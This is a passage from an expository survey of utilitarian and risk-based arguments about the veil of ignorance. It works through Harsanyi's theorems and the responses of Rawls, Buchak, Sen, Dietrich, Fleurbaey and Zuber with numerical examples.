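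Harsanyi's *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953) combined an equal chance of occupying each position with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of choice. According to Mongin and Pivato, the note is ambiguous about whose preferences the observer uses. Harsanyi suggested in 1955, and stated explicitly in a 1977 book, that the observer should judge each position by the preferences of the person who holds it. An observer who dislikes opera would then value a season ticket highly when imagining the life of an opera lover.

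The formal version has two lotteries. An identity lottery $z$ gives the observer a probability $z_i$ of becoming person $i$. An outcome lottery $\ell$ gives the probabilities of what then happens in the society, since policies can have uncertain results. Harsanyi's theorem needs three assumptions:

- **Equal chances.** One policy is better than another if and only if the observer prefers it when every $z_i$ is $1/n$, for a society of $n$ people.
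- **Acceptance.** An observer who was certain to become person $i$ would rank outcome lotteries exactly as person $i$ does.
- **Expected utility.** The observer's preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms for every combination of identities and outcomes.

It follows that the value of a policy is

$$W(\ell)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}U_i(\ell),$$

where $U_i$ is a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function that represents person $i$'s preferences.

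Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use fruit to explain the proof. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so each person's utility scale can run from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. If Ann is indifferent between an apple and a gamble that gives a banana with probability 0.8 and a coconut otherwise, the apple has utility 0.8 for her. By acceptance, an observer certain to become Ann would also be indifferent between the two.

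The observer also has a utility scale, which covers both lives. Suppose being Ann with a banana has utility 0.9 on this scale and being Ann with a coconut has utility 0.1. Ann's own utility for an apple is 0.8, so being Ann with an apple must have utility 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Suppose also that being Bob with a banana has utility 0.7 and being Bob with a coconut has utility 0.1. If Bob's own utility for a strawberry is 0.5, being Bob with a strawberry has utility 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4. An equal chance of being Ann with the apple or Bob with the strawberry then has utility (0.74 + 0.4)/2 = 0.57. So the observer averages Ann's and Bob's utilities after converting them to a common scale.

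That move sets the weights. Ann's scale takes up 0.8 of the observer's scale, and Bob's takes up 0.6. If the planner can replace either Ann's coconut with an apple or Bob's with a banana, the observer gains 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 in Ann's life or 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 in Bob's, and so helps Ann. A second observer, for whom Ann's scale takes up 0.6 and Bob's 0.8, compares 0.48 with 0.8 and helps Bob. Both observers satisfy all three assumptions. Acceptance makes them agree with Ann about Ann's life and with Bob about Bob's, but it does not determine how the two lives compare.

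Harsanyi conceded this, though he believed that observers who knew enough about people's psychology, biology and culture would come to agree. Mongin and Pivato add that ignoring one's taste for luxuries may well make one's judgements fairer, but a person who sets aside all their preferences gives up much of their identity, and it becomes unclear who is judging. The theorem also leaves open whether the utilities it averages measure well-being, and the same question arises for Harsanyi's other theorem.

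### When people differ in their attitude to risk

Ann and Bob may also differ in how much they dislike risk. Suppose an observer thinks that being Ann with any share of a cake is as good as being Bob with the same share. Each is then offered a coin toss that gives them either the whole cake or nothing. Ann finds the toss as good as half the cake for certain, and the more cautious Bob finds it as good as a third.

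Harsanyi's axioms do not allow this combination of judgements. The observer gives the whole cake the same value in either life, say 1, and no cake the value 0. By expected utility, the toss is worth 0.5 whoever faces it. By acceptance, half a cake in Ann's life is then worth 0.5, and so is a third of a cake in Bob's. But the observer thought a third was worth the same in both lives, so it would also be worth 0.5 in Ann's, although Ann prefers half to a third. To keep the axioms, the observer would have to say that a third of a cake does as much for Bob as half does for Ann, merely because Bob is cautious. The conflict arises because a single utility function for each person has to represent both that person's aversion to risk and the observer's comparisons between people.

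Grant and colleagues separate the two by limiting each axiom to the person who faces the lottery in question. The members of society face outcome lotteries, which the paper calls life chances. Only the observer faces identity lotteries, or accidents of birth. The main axiom of expected utility is independence: mixing two options with the same third one, in the same proportions, never changes which is better. Grant and colleagues apply it to each person's preferences among life chances, and to the observer's preferences among accidents of birth. They keep acceptance and assume that, whenever someone prefers one outcome lottery to another, someone else has the opposite preference. The observer then values a combination of lotteries by

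$$V(z,\ell)=\sum_i z_i\,\phi_i\big(U_i(\ell)\big),$$

where each $\phi_i$ is an increasing function that turns person $i$'s expected utility into the observer's valuation of that person's life.

Let $U_i$ be 1 for getting the whole cake and 0 for getting none, so the toss has expected utility 0.5 for both people. The observer can choose $\phi$ so that its value at 0.5 is 0.5 for Ann and 1/3 for Bob. The toss is then worth more in Ann's life than in Bob's, as it should be, and equal shares of cake are still worth the same in both lives.

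The functions also matter if everybody has the same attitude to risk. Suppose Ann and Bob both want an indivisible item, and for either of them having it is worth 1 and lacking it is worth 0. If $\phi(u)=\sqrt u$ for both people, giving the item to Ann is worth 0.5(1) + 0.5(0) = 0.5 to the observer. Tossing a coin for it gives each person an expected utility of 0.5, so the toss is worth $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71, to the observer. Harsanyi's observer values both policies at 0.5. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a fair-minded person might prefer the coin. Harsanyi replied that the "great lottery of (pre-)life" had already given everyone an equal chance of being each person, so a further lottery added nothing.

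Grant and colleagues show that this dispute is about whether a real chance and an imaginary one are worth the same. Under their assumptions, every $\phi_i$ is concave exactly when the observer prefers real life chances to imaginary accidents of birth. An observer who is always indifferent between the two is a Harsanyi utilitarian. Harsanyi's axioms imply this indifference without stating it, because they apply independence to mixtures of both lotteries at once.

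An observer could also have the opposite preference. If everyone in a society dreads risk and the observer is nearly indifferent to it, the observer might prefer a world in which people's fates are already settled at birth, because the uncertainty would then be in the imaginary lottery, where it distresses nobody.

Even if all observers knew enough to agree on how well off each person would be under each outcome lottery, they could still feel differently about the identity lottery, and so recommend different policies. Grant and colleagues get full agreement, and utilitarianism, only by assuming that the observer's utility, the person's welfare and the person's von Neumann-Morgenstern utility are all the same number. This assumes much more than rational choice, from which Harsanyi claimed to derive utilitarianism.

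### Rawls's objections and Harsanyi's reply

Rawls's version of the veil, which he called the original position, hides more. The people behind it choose principles for a society's basic institutions as representatives of its social classes, and they have no basis for assigning a probability to ending up in any class. He also denied that they could know each person's idea of a good life well enough to put everyone's utility on a common scale. He thought they could still tell which group would be worst off under each arrangement, which is all they need to know to apply maximin.

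People often defend equal chances with Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when nothing favours one over another. A standard objection is that the result depends on how one lists the possibilities. Under Policy X, an observer who assumes an equal chance of being in each of the four groups gets an average of (1 + 4 + 6 + 7)/4 = 4.5, while one who assumes an equal chance of being each individual gets 4.01.

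Rawls had two reasons to use maximin besides the missing probabilities. People in the original position care little about gains above what they can guarantee themselves, and the alternatives to his principles could turn out far worse than that guaranteed level. He also argued that people must be able to live with the result. Suppose a policy takes 10 units from the worse off so that the better off can have 20 more. The worse off would have to accept having less just so that others could have more, which Rawls considered an extreme psychological demand. Under maximin, the better off would have to forgo their gain, but they would still be the more fortunate.

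Harsanyi replied in a 1975 critique that maximin is a poor rule for ordinary decisions. In his example, someone in New York can keep a tedious, badly paid job or take an excellent one in Chicago, but must fly there to start the next day. The worst outcome of flying is death in a crash, so under maximin they should keep the bad job, however unlikely a crash is. He added that people who used maximin behind the veil would be acting as if they were almost certain to become the worst-off member of society, though they would have no reason to believe this.

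Harsanyi said that the equal chances give every member of society's interests the same weight in advance. This answers the objection to Laplace's principle, because the probabilities no longer describe a state of ignorance. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk likewise call Rawls's ground for excluding probabilities spurious. Mongin and Pivato think the answer has a drawback, since the veil was supposed to keep direct ethical assumptions to a minimum, and the equal weights would be such an assumption. If the observer instead forms subjective probabilities of being each person, the weights will generally be unequal and may differ between observers.

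Harsanyi's reply works better against maximin as a general rule than against Rawls's use of it. Rawls thought the original position was special because it has enormous stakes and no probabilities, whereas the traveller in Harsanyi's example knows that crashes are rare. But Rawls's second reason for maximin is a claim about how much people care about gains above a minimum, and someone could accept his description of the original position and still give those gains some weight.

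### Buchak's choice on behalf of a stranger

Buchak takes this middle position, with an argument that has five premises:

1. Everyone behind the veil assigns the same utility to a given outcome in a given person's life.
2. They assign an equal probability to being each person.
3. They maximise risk-weighted expected utility, the rule that weights each gain by a function $r$ of its probability.
4. We should ascribe to them the most risk-avoidant attitude that is still reasonable.
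5. What they prefer determines how we should distribute benefits.

Buchak concludes that society should use rank weights that favour the worse off, and should derive them from the most cautious reasonable $r$. Buchak adopts the first two premises from Harsanyi without defending them, and had argued for the third in earlier work. The fourth is new, and is needed because Buchak thinks many attitudes to risk are rational, so the veil alone would give many answers.

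To defend it, Buchak asks how we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we do not know. An acquaintance has hurt a shoulder, and the cause is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat brings great relief for a spasm but causes intense pain if the muscle is pulled. Ice does nothing for a spasm, leaving moderate pain, but gives mild relief for a pulled muscle. Suppose the utilities are as follows.

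| | Spasm | Pulled muscle | Expected utility | With $r(p)=p^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 9 | 0 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| Ice | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3.5 |

Some people would reasonably use heat on their own shoulder, but Buchak thinks we should put ice on the acquaintance's, because we may not expose people to a risk they might not have taken. If the chance of a pulled muscle were only 0.1, however, heat would be the better choice even with $r(p)=p^2$, since it would be worth 0.81 × 9 = 7.29 and ice about 3.02.

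Tastes work differently from attitudes to risk. Someone buying ice cream for an acquaintance whose preference they don't know can pick chocolate or vanilla, and might reasonably pick chocolate on learning that most people prefer it. But learning that most people would risk the heat does not justify using it if a sizeable minority would refuse. Buchak concludes that we should default to caution when taking risks for other people, though there is no such default for tastes. Once we know which risks someone is willing to take, we should choose as they would.

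Buchak bases the default on how we could justify our choice afterwards. A person in intense pain can ask why we did not use ice, and "it might have been a spasm" sounds irresponsible. A person whose spasm we treated with ice can also ask why they are still in moderate pain. We owe both of them a justification, so maximin is too extreme, but we owe the person in the worse state a stronger one. Buchak therefore picks the most cautious reasonable attitude, because no reasonable person could demand a stronger justification.

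Suppose the reasonable attitudes to risk range from $r(p)=p$ to $r(p)=p^2$. People behind the veil then all use $p^2$, and they choose Policy Y over Policy X by 4 to 3.10. After the veil lifts, each person may adopt any attitude to risk. The same person can therefore consistently take the start-up job and oppose Policy X, because the start-up job puts only that person at risk.

Buchak offers two defences of the fifth premise. The first is that the conditions behind the veil remove whatever distorts moral judgement. People there do not know who they are, and Buchak would also have them set aside their actual attitudes to risk and their affection for others, since otherwise someone with many friends would count for more than someone with none. The second is that the premises and the conclusion support each other. A society must justify its arrangements to everyone who could have done better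 under different ones, and must give stronger reasons to the people who are worse off. Buchak departs from Rawls on how much the better off can be expected to accept. They could easily accept losing 10 units so that the worse off gain 20, and fairly easily accept losing 20 so that the worse off gain 10, but perhaps not losing 2,000 for the same 10.

### Testing Buchak's premises

Assuming an equal chance of being anyone in society requires more knowledge than it seems to. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, points out that the chance of landing in a social class is then the share of people in it. The people behind the veil must therefore know how large each class would be under every principle they consider. Under a principle that maximises average utility, class sizes depend on how people trade work against leisure, how much they mind others having more, and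 the state of technology. Weithman doubts that anyone could know these sizes.

Buchak had anticipated the objection in a 2023 article, asking what would follow if we discovered laws that predict class sizes. Knowing them would not help anyone favour their own interests, so Buchak sees no reason for the veil to hide them. Weithman replies that such laws would hold only under particular social conditions. A principle chosen in light of those conditions could not be used to criticise them, and criticising such conditions is the purpose of the most basic principles of justice. The objection concerns Rawls's question about a society's basic institutions, and Weithman allows that Buchak's approach may suit narrower questions, such as how to distribute scarce medical resources.

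The way people weigh gambles may also be a poor guide to policy. In a 1993 book, Quiggin considered people behind the veil who weight outcomes by rank. People commonly give too much weight to small chances of both very good and very bad outcomes. With five equally likely positions, for example, they might use weights of 0.3, 0.15, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.3 from worst to best. They would then approve taking one unit from each of the middle three positions to give one unit each to the poorest and the richest, even if the third unit were lost, because they would value the gains at 0.6 and the losses at 0.4. Quiggin did not find this convincing, and saw no reason why a weighting that suits gambles should also suit social choice.

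Buchak replies that this doubt applies to Quiggin's own weights, which represent mistaken beliefs, but not to a reasonable attitude to risk, which contains no mistake to carry over. This reply works only if Buchak's account of rationality is right. It also makes the fourth premise essential, because Buchak acknowledges that giving people behind the veil the typical or median attitude to risk would again favour both the very poor and the very rich.

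Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, accepts risk-weighted choice for the sake of argument and asks what happens when the policies are risky. Suppose two states are equally likely and everyone, including the observer, uses $r(p)=p^2$. Ann and Bob each give their worse state a weight of 3/4 and their better state 1/4. The observer could turn out to be either person in either state, and gives these four equally likely positions weights of 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16 from worst to best.

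| | Ann, in states 1 and 2 | Bob, in states 1 and 2 | Value to Ann | Value to Bob | Value to the observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy C | 31, 31 | 12, 16 | 31 | 13 | 18 |
| Policy D | 30, 30 | 10, 20 | 30 | 12.5 | 18.125 |

Ann and Bob both prefer C, but the observer, who will turn out to be one of them, prefers D. Bob gives little weight to the extra 4 units he gets from D in state 2, because that state is his best case. The observer sees both of Bob's outcomes as bad positions and gives them much more similar weights.

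Because states and persons correspond, the same numbers produce a second conflict. Let the first pair be what Ann and Bob get in state 1, and the second pair what they get in state 2. With rank weights of 3/4 for the worse off and 1/4 for the better off, C gives the better distribution in both states, by 31 to 30 in state 1 and by 13 to 12.5 in state 2. The observer still chooses D, so whichever state occurs, the society gets a distribution that is worse by its own rule. An observer who averages never faces either conflict, because the average of the four positions is the same whether we group them by person or by state.

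Buchak's 2017 argument covers only policies without risk, so it does not itself lead to these choices. But real policies are risky, and Buchak justifies a policy to each citizen by saying they would have chosen it behind the veil. That justification is hard to give Ann and Bob if both, knowing who they are and sharing the observer's attitude to risk, would have chosen the other policy.

### What each version can prove

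Quiggin, in *Expected utility*, reads Rawls and Harsanyi as both using the veil of ignorance, but with different rules for choice under uncertainty. The other versions also differ mainly in what they assume about risk.

| Version | Chance of being each person | Attitude to risk | Rule for distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey | equal | the observer's own | average of the observer's utility from each person's circumstances |
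| Harsanyi | equal | expected utility for all lotteries together | average utility |
| Grant and colleagues | equal, or any other | each person's own for life chances, the observer's for accidents of birth | average of transformed expected utilities |
| Rawls | unknown | concern only for the worst case | the worst-off position first |
| Buchak | equal | the most cautious reasonable one | rank weights that favour the worse off |

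Observers with an equal chance of being anyone agree about some policies. If a given income is worth the same in every life, rank dominance and the generalised Lorenz curve settle the same comparisons behind the veil as they do for gambles. But observers can disagree about policies X and Y, because Y is better for the bottom fifth and X is better for the top 30 percent. The choice between them depends on how cautious the observer is, and not knowing who one will be does not determine how cautious one should be.

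## What does Harsanyi's aggregation theorem prove about a planner?

Harsanyi's second argument for utilitarianism does without the veil of ignorance. He set it out in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Its planner knows who everybody is and ranks lotteries, meaning gambles with known probabilities, whose prizes are outcomes for the whole society. Harsanyi made three assumptions:

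- Each person ranks the lotteries by expected utility.
- The planner also ranks them by expected utility.
- Whenever everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the planner is indifferent too.

It follows that the planner's utility for any lottery $\ell$ is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant:

$$W(\ell)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i\,U_i(\ell)+b.$$

Economists call this the aggregation theorem. Earlier utilitarians, including Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, assumed that welfare should be added up across people but gave little reason for adding it rather than combining it some other way. None of Harsanyi's assumptions mentions adding utilities across people.

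### The smallest case

Suppose outcome $x$ gives Ann utility 1 and Bob 0, $y$ gives Ann 0 and Bob 1, and $z$ gives each 0.5. A fair coin toss between $x$ and $y$ gives each person an expected utility of 0.5, the same as $z$. Both are therefore indifferent between the toss and $z$, so the planner must be too. Because the planner uses expected utility, it must value both the toss and $z$ at the average of the values it assigns to $x$ and $y$.

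A planner who thinks $x$ and $y$ equally good must then think $z$ no better than either. Many people would think $z$ better, because somebody gets 0 under $x$ and under $y$ but nobody does under $z$. The next table compares a planner who adds utilities with two planners who care about the worse-off person.

| How the planner values a lottery | $x$ | $y$ | $z$ | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of expected utilities | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
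| Expected value of the lower utility | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Lower of the two expected utilities | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The planner in the second row uses expected utility but prefers $z$ to the toss, although Ann and Bob are indifferent. The planner in the third row agrees with Ann and Bob but violates expected utility by valuing the toss more than either of its possible outcomes.

The assumption about individuals also matters. If Ann and Bob used rank weights with $r(p)=p^2$, the toss would be worth only 0.25 to each of them, and both would prefer $z$. A planner could then agree with them while treating $x$ and $y$ as equally good and ranking $z$ above both.

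Everyone must also agree about the probabilities. Suppose $x$ happens if a horse wins and $y$ happens if it loses. Ann thinks the horse has a 0.8 chance of winning, and Bob thinks 0.2. Each expects a utility of 0.8 from the race, so both prefer it to an outcome that gives each of them 0.6 for certain. But a planner who adds utilities values the race at 1, whatever the horse's chances, and the certain outcome at 1.2. Mongin and Pivato consider the theorem's failure to extend from risk to uncertainty a serious problem for any use of it, since people usually disagree about probabilities.

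### Why the planner has to add

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof of the two-person case that needs almost no mathematics. Suppose any utility for Ann can occur with any utility for Bob, and let $W(a,b)$ be the planner's utility when Ann has $a$ and Bob has $b$. The zero point of the planner's scale is arbitrary, so we can set $W(0,0)=0$.

1. If two lotteries give Ann the same expected utility and also give Bob the same expected utility, both people are indifferent between them. The planner must be indifferent too, so only the pair of expected utilities matters.
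2. Suppose Ann has 0.8 and Bob has 0. For both of them, this is as good as a lottery that gives $(1,0)$ with probability 0.8 and $(0,0)$ otherwise. The planner therefore values it at $0.8\,W(1,0)$. By the same argument, giving Bob 0.5 and Ann 0 is worth $0.5\,W(0,1)$.
3. Now compare a coin toss between $(0.8,0.5)$ and $(0,0)$ with a coin toss between $(0.8,0)$ and $(0,0.5)$. Ann expects 0.4 from either toss and Bob expects 0.25, so the two tosses are equally good. Hence $0.5\,W(0.8,0.5)=0.5\,W(0.8,0)+0.5\,W(0,0.5)$.

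Doubling both sides and substituting the values from step 2 gives

$$W(0.8,0.5)=0.8\,W(1,0)+0.5\,W(0,1).$$

If the planner values $(1,0)$ at 0.6 and $(0,1)$ at 0.4, then she values $(0.8,0.5)$ at 0.68. The same steps work for any other utilities and for larger populations.

Step 3 connects benefits that people receive together with benefits they have separate chances of receiving. Neither Ann nor Bob cares whether the other is lucky at the same time, so the planner can't care either, and therefore can't care how their fortunes compare. The rest of the argument follows from expected utility, which values a lottery by adding up the values of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

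Harsanyi's own proof also assumed that individual outcomes can occur in any combination, but he did not say so until 1992. The theorem holds without it, but the weights may not be unique. If $x$, $y$ and $z$ are the only outcomes, Ann's and Bob's utilities always add up to 1. Weights of 2 for Ann and 1 for Bob then give the same ranking as weights of 1 and 0, because $2U_A+U_B=U_A+1$.

### Weights on people and weights on states

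The planner's formula has the same form as expected utility, with persons in place of states and weights in place of probabilities. Harsanyi pointed out this parallel. A rational chooser must act as if assigning probabilities to the states, even without enough evidence to justify particular numbers. He argued that a rational and impartial planner must likewise act as if making quantitative comparisons between people's utilities.

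But Harsanyi's third assumption does not guarantee that the weights are positive, as probabilities are. Suppose a planner subtracts Bob's utility from Ann's. This planner is indifferent whenever Ann and Bob both are, so all three assumptions hold. But the planner would be indifferent between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and would count every gain for Bob as a loss. A chooser who treated a state this way would in effect give it a negative probability, and would sometimes pick a gamble that is worse in that state and better in none. The stronger Pareto principle rules this out. If only Bob gains, the planner's utility must rise, so Bob's weight must be positive. In a footnote to the 1955 paper, Harsanyi suggested adding a principle of this kind.

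Equal weights need a further assumption, because weights mean little until something fixes the units of people's utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk fix them with a principle of impartiality, under which swapping two people's levels of well-being makes an outcome neither better nor worse. Suppose Ann has well-being $w$ and Bob has $v$, and then they swap. With the weights included in the utilities, the principle requires

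$$U_A(w)+U_B(v)=U_A(v)+U_B(w).$$

With $w$ fixed, $U_B(v)$ must differ from $U_A(v)$ by the same constant for every $v$. The constant does not affect comparisons between outcomes, so we can use a single function of well-being for both people. The principle concerns only levels of well-being, but together with the theorem it also determines how to compare gains.

This requires everyone to have the same attitude to risks in well-being. The example of two people who value a gamble on a cake differently, which was a problem for Harsanyi's impartial observer, is a problem here too. If half a cake gives the same well-being in either life, the planner cannot satisfy Harsanyi's assumptions, respect both people's attitudes to the gamble and be impartial in this sense all at once.

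Philosophers disagree about whether the theorem itself involves comparisons between people. John Broome wrote that it presupposes them, while Richard Jeffrey wrote that it lets us derive them from a fair social ranking. Jacob Nebel has argued more recently that it does neither. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Nebel, because the weights convert each person's utility into the planner's utility, and the theorem adds only the planner's utilities.

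### Does the sum add up well-being?

The economist Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that the theorem adds von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, whereas utilitarianism adds well-being. John Weymark developed the objection in 1991. Everyone accepts that the two scales rank riskless outcomes in the same order. But so does any increasing function of utility, such as the square of a positive utility, and these functions give different sizes for the same gains. Economists single out von Neumann-Morgenstern utility because its expected value represents preferences among gambles, but this does not show that it measures how much better one life is than another.

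Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. If two people each have a well-being of 5, their utilities add up to about 4.47. If one has 10 and the other 0, the sum is about 3.16. Total well-being is the same in both cases, but a planner who adds utilities prefers the equal distribution, and so is a prioritarian about well-being rather than a utilitarian.

Because utility is the square root of well-being, the utilities $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ correspond to the same levels of well-being, but a utility of 0.5 corresponds to well-being of only 0.25. Total well-being is therefore 1 under $x$ and 0.5 under $z$, yet a planner with equal weights is indifferent between them. The planner would give up half of all well-being for equality. Ann and Bob have the same attitude to risk in their own lives as the planner has to inequality, since each is indifferent between well-being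 of 0.25 for certain and an even chance of 1 or 0.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that the theorem is important even if Sen is right, because it links how much a planner should mind inequality in well-being to how much people should mind risk to their own. Risk neutrality leads to utilitarianism and risk aversion to prioritarianism. Utilitarians would therefore have to show that a gamble is exactly as good for a person as its expected well-being, which Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis. The hypothesis seems implausible at first, since it implies that an even chance of doubling one's well-being or losing it all is as good as keeping what one has. An indirect argument for it is that if impartiality already requires everyone to have the same attitude to risk in well-being, neutrality is the natural candidate because it favours neither caution nor daring. This argument is weaker for anyone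 who takes the required agreement as a reason to doubt the assumptions.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, defend the theorem against Sen in another way. They start with a utilitarian ranking of riskless outcomes by a sum of individual utilities that does not come from preferences about risk. They assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries while meeting the theorem's conditions. Any planner who meets those conditions must then rank riskless outcomes by a weighted version of the same sum.

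The assumption about lotteries excludes the square-root case. In that case, the utilitarian ranking puts $x$ and $y$ level, with a total of 1 each, and $z$ below them, with 0.5. But Ann and Bob are indifferent between $z$ and a toss between $x$ and $y$, so any extension that met the conditions would have to put $z$ level with $x$ and $y$. Someone who finds the square-root case plausible therefore has a reason to reject the assumption.

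#### Whether the dispute is about words

Harsanyi thought there was nothing to explain. He called it a "cumbersome camouflage operation" for Sen to want planners to add up von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities while refusing to call them welfare. Sen had already said in a 1976 paper that his own welfare numbers expressed a view, reached by introspection, about how well off people are and how large the gaps between them are.

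Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, suggests that Harsanyi and Sen may have disagreed about what gives a concept its meaning. Harsanyi may have thought that a quantity needs a measurement procedure, which choices among gambles provide, while Sen was content to take the quantity as basic. Greaves thinks neither view is right in general, and argues that the word "well-being" did not refer to any one scale before decision theory.

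Greaves compares well-being to the size of boxes. We can tell which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which fits through a door. But if one cube has sides twice as long as another's, each face has four times the area and the cube has eight times the volume, and the ordinary meaning of "bigger" doesn't settle which of these numbers measures how much bigger it is. Likewise, people could say that one life was better than another without having settled how to measure how much better it was. If so, Harsanyi was free to use von Neumann-Morgenstern utility as the measure, and his conclusion is as close to the original utilitarianism as one could reasonably ask. Greaves is tentative about the historical claim that the measure was unsettled, and accepts that the theorem supports at most a weighted sum.

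Some of the other scales would be no more neutral. Health economists sometimes ask how many people in one condition would matter as much as one person in another, but a scale built on the answers assumes that benefits add up across people. The UK health survey compares years in poor health with years in full health, and this method assumes that extra years do not gradually become less valuable.

People can also compare changes in well-being directly. If moving from a neutral life to a decent one is as good as moving from the decent life to an excellent one, the decent life is halfway between the other two. This method makes few assumptions and does not use gambles. Someone who trusts such judgements has a definite scale of well-being and can ask whether it matches von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, so for them Sen's objection is substantive. If the scales differ as in the square-root case,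 a planner who wants the most well-being will choose $x$ over $z$ and has to reject one of Harsanyi's assumptions.

### A welfare scale without attitudes to risk

Critics of Harsanyi have lacked an alternative welfare scale that can be derived from the same evidence, which is how people rank gambles. Dietrich (2026) proposes one in *Welfare vs. Utility*, where von Neumann-Morgenstern utility reflects both the welfare a person gets from outcomes and the person's attitude to risks in welfare. Alaoui and Penta (2025) similarly argue in *What's in a u?* that, under expected utility, risk aversion depends on a separate attitude to pure risk as well as on the declining value of extra money.

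Dietrich's main assumption is that a person's attitude to risks in welfare stays the same at every level of welfare. If an even chance of welfare 1 or 2 is as good as 1.4 for certain, then an even chance of 2 or 3 must be as good as 2.4. Harsanyi's view is the special case in which the certain equivalent is always the average, here 1.5. Under the more general assumption, utility $U$ depends on welfare $w$ by the formula

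$$U=\frac{e^{\rho w}-1}{\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is negative for someone averse to risks in welfare and positive for someone who likes them. When $\rho$ is 0, utility equals welfare.

Two more assumptions make the scale unique. The first is that welfare has no upper or lower limit. For a risk-averse person, the formula then implies that utility approaches a ceiling of $-1/\rho$ as welfare rises, so the ceiling determines $\rho$. The second is that everyone has welfare 0 at some reference point, such as the poverty line, and that small gains there are worth the same to everyone.

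For example, suppose the reference income is 10 (in thousands a year) and people have constant relative risk aversion $\varepsilon$, as in Atkinson's family of functions. Dietrich's method gives all of them the same welfare function, $10\ln(\text{income}/10)$.

| Income | Utility if $\varepsilon=0.5$ | Utility if $\varepsilon=2$ | Welfare in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −5.86 | −10 | −6.93 |
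| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 8.28 | 5 | 6.93 |

Suppose a planner can give two people incomes of 10 each, or give one of them 20 and the other 5. If both have $\varepsilon=2$, their utilities add up to 0 with equal incomes and −5 with unequal ones, so a planner who adds utilities prefers equality. If both have $\varepsilon=0.5$, the sums are 0 and 2.42, and the planner prefers inequality. A planner who adds welfare is indifferent in both cases. Dietrich concludes that Harsanyi was in effect a prioritarian, on the plausible assumption that people dislike risks in welfare. He adds that redistributing by utility tends to favour risk-averse people over people who like risk, and he sees no ethical reason to reward risk aversion.

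In Dietrich's restatement of the theorem, Harsanyi's assumptions determine the planner's ranking but not a numerical measure of social welfare. If we take each person's expected utility first, the sum $\sum_i U_i$ and its exponential rank every lottery in the same way. To identify social welfare with the sum itself, Harsanyi needed a further condition, that the planner is neutral towards risks in social welfare. Dietrich questions this condition when people are averse to risks in welfare. He proposes that the planner should add up people's welfare when there is no risk, and use the average of their risk attitudes, measured by $\rho$, when there is.

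This planner uses expected utility but cannot always respect unanimous indifference. Suppose Ann and Bob both dislike risks in welfare, and a coin toss will give each of them 1 or 0. Both are indifferent between winning or losing together and having exactly one of them win, because each has the same chance of winning either way. The planner prefers that exactly one of them win, because total welfare is then certain to be 1 rather than 2 or 0.

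The method depends heavily on its assumption that welfare has no upper or lower limit. It infers $\rho$ from how utility behaves at extreme incomes, where researchers have no observations, so the result depends on the formula they fit to choices at ordinary incomes. The method also relies on an assumption about the reference point, which makes people's welfare comparable without any evidence that it is the same at that point.

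### A puzzle that begins with one person

Dietrich wants to keep attitudes to risk out of comparisons that involve no risk. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020), in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, prove that this aim has a cost even before questions of inequality arise. They ask how to compare the situations of people who may have different preferences, and consider three principles:

- If one person's situation is at least as good as another's in every state, it is at least as good overall.
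- When we compare two gambles for the same person, we follow that person's preferences.
- When there is no risk, attitudes to risk are irrelevant, so two people who rank certain outcomes in the same order are equally well off with the same outcome.

No ranking satisfies all three. Suppose Ann's utility is the square root of her income and Bob's utility equals his income. Both prefer more income to less, so they rank guaranteed incomes in the same order. A gamble pays 10,000 or 40,000 with equal probability. Ann finds it as good as a guaranteed 22,500, because her expected utility is the average of 100 and 200, which is 150, the square root of 22,500. Bob finds it as good as a guaranteed 25,000.

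If Ann and Bob both hold the gamble, they have the same income in each state, so they are equally well off in each state and therefore equally well off with the gamble. They are also equally well off if each has a certain 22,500. Since Ann is as well off with the gamble as with 22,500, Bob must be too, but he prefers the gamble.

A planner can avoid the contradiction in three ways. One is to compare people by their certainty equivalents, which gives up the principle about states. Suppose Ann holds the gamble above and Bob holds one that pays 9,000 or 37,000. Bob's certainty equivalent is 23,000 and Ann's is 22,500, so this planner considers Bob better off, although Ann will have the higher income whatever happens. Fleurbaey and Zuber describe an education programme that would make future people less averse to risk, which might raise their certainty equivalents, but would leave them poorer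 in every state. A planner who adopted it would therefore want to cancel it as soon as the state was known. They consider comparing people by certainty equivalents the least attractive of the three options.

Another way is to judge everyone's gambles with one standard utility function, whatever their own attitudes to risk. If the standard function is risk-neutral, the planner will greatly overestimate the welfare of a cautious person who faces a large possible loss.

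The remaining option is to let attitudes to risk affect comparisons even when there is no risk, as Harsanyi did by adding von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. Fleurbaey and Zuber suggest scaling the utilities so that aversion to risk counts as a burden. A cautious person who ends up with 40,000 would then count as worse off than a bolder person with the same income. Fleurbaey and Zuber consider both this option and a standard function reasonable, but they know of no theory a planner could use to choose the standard function.

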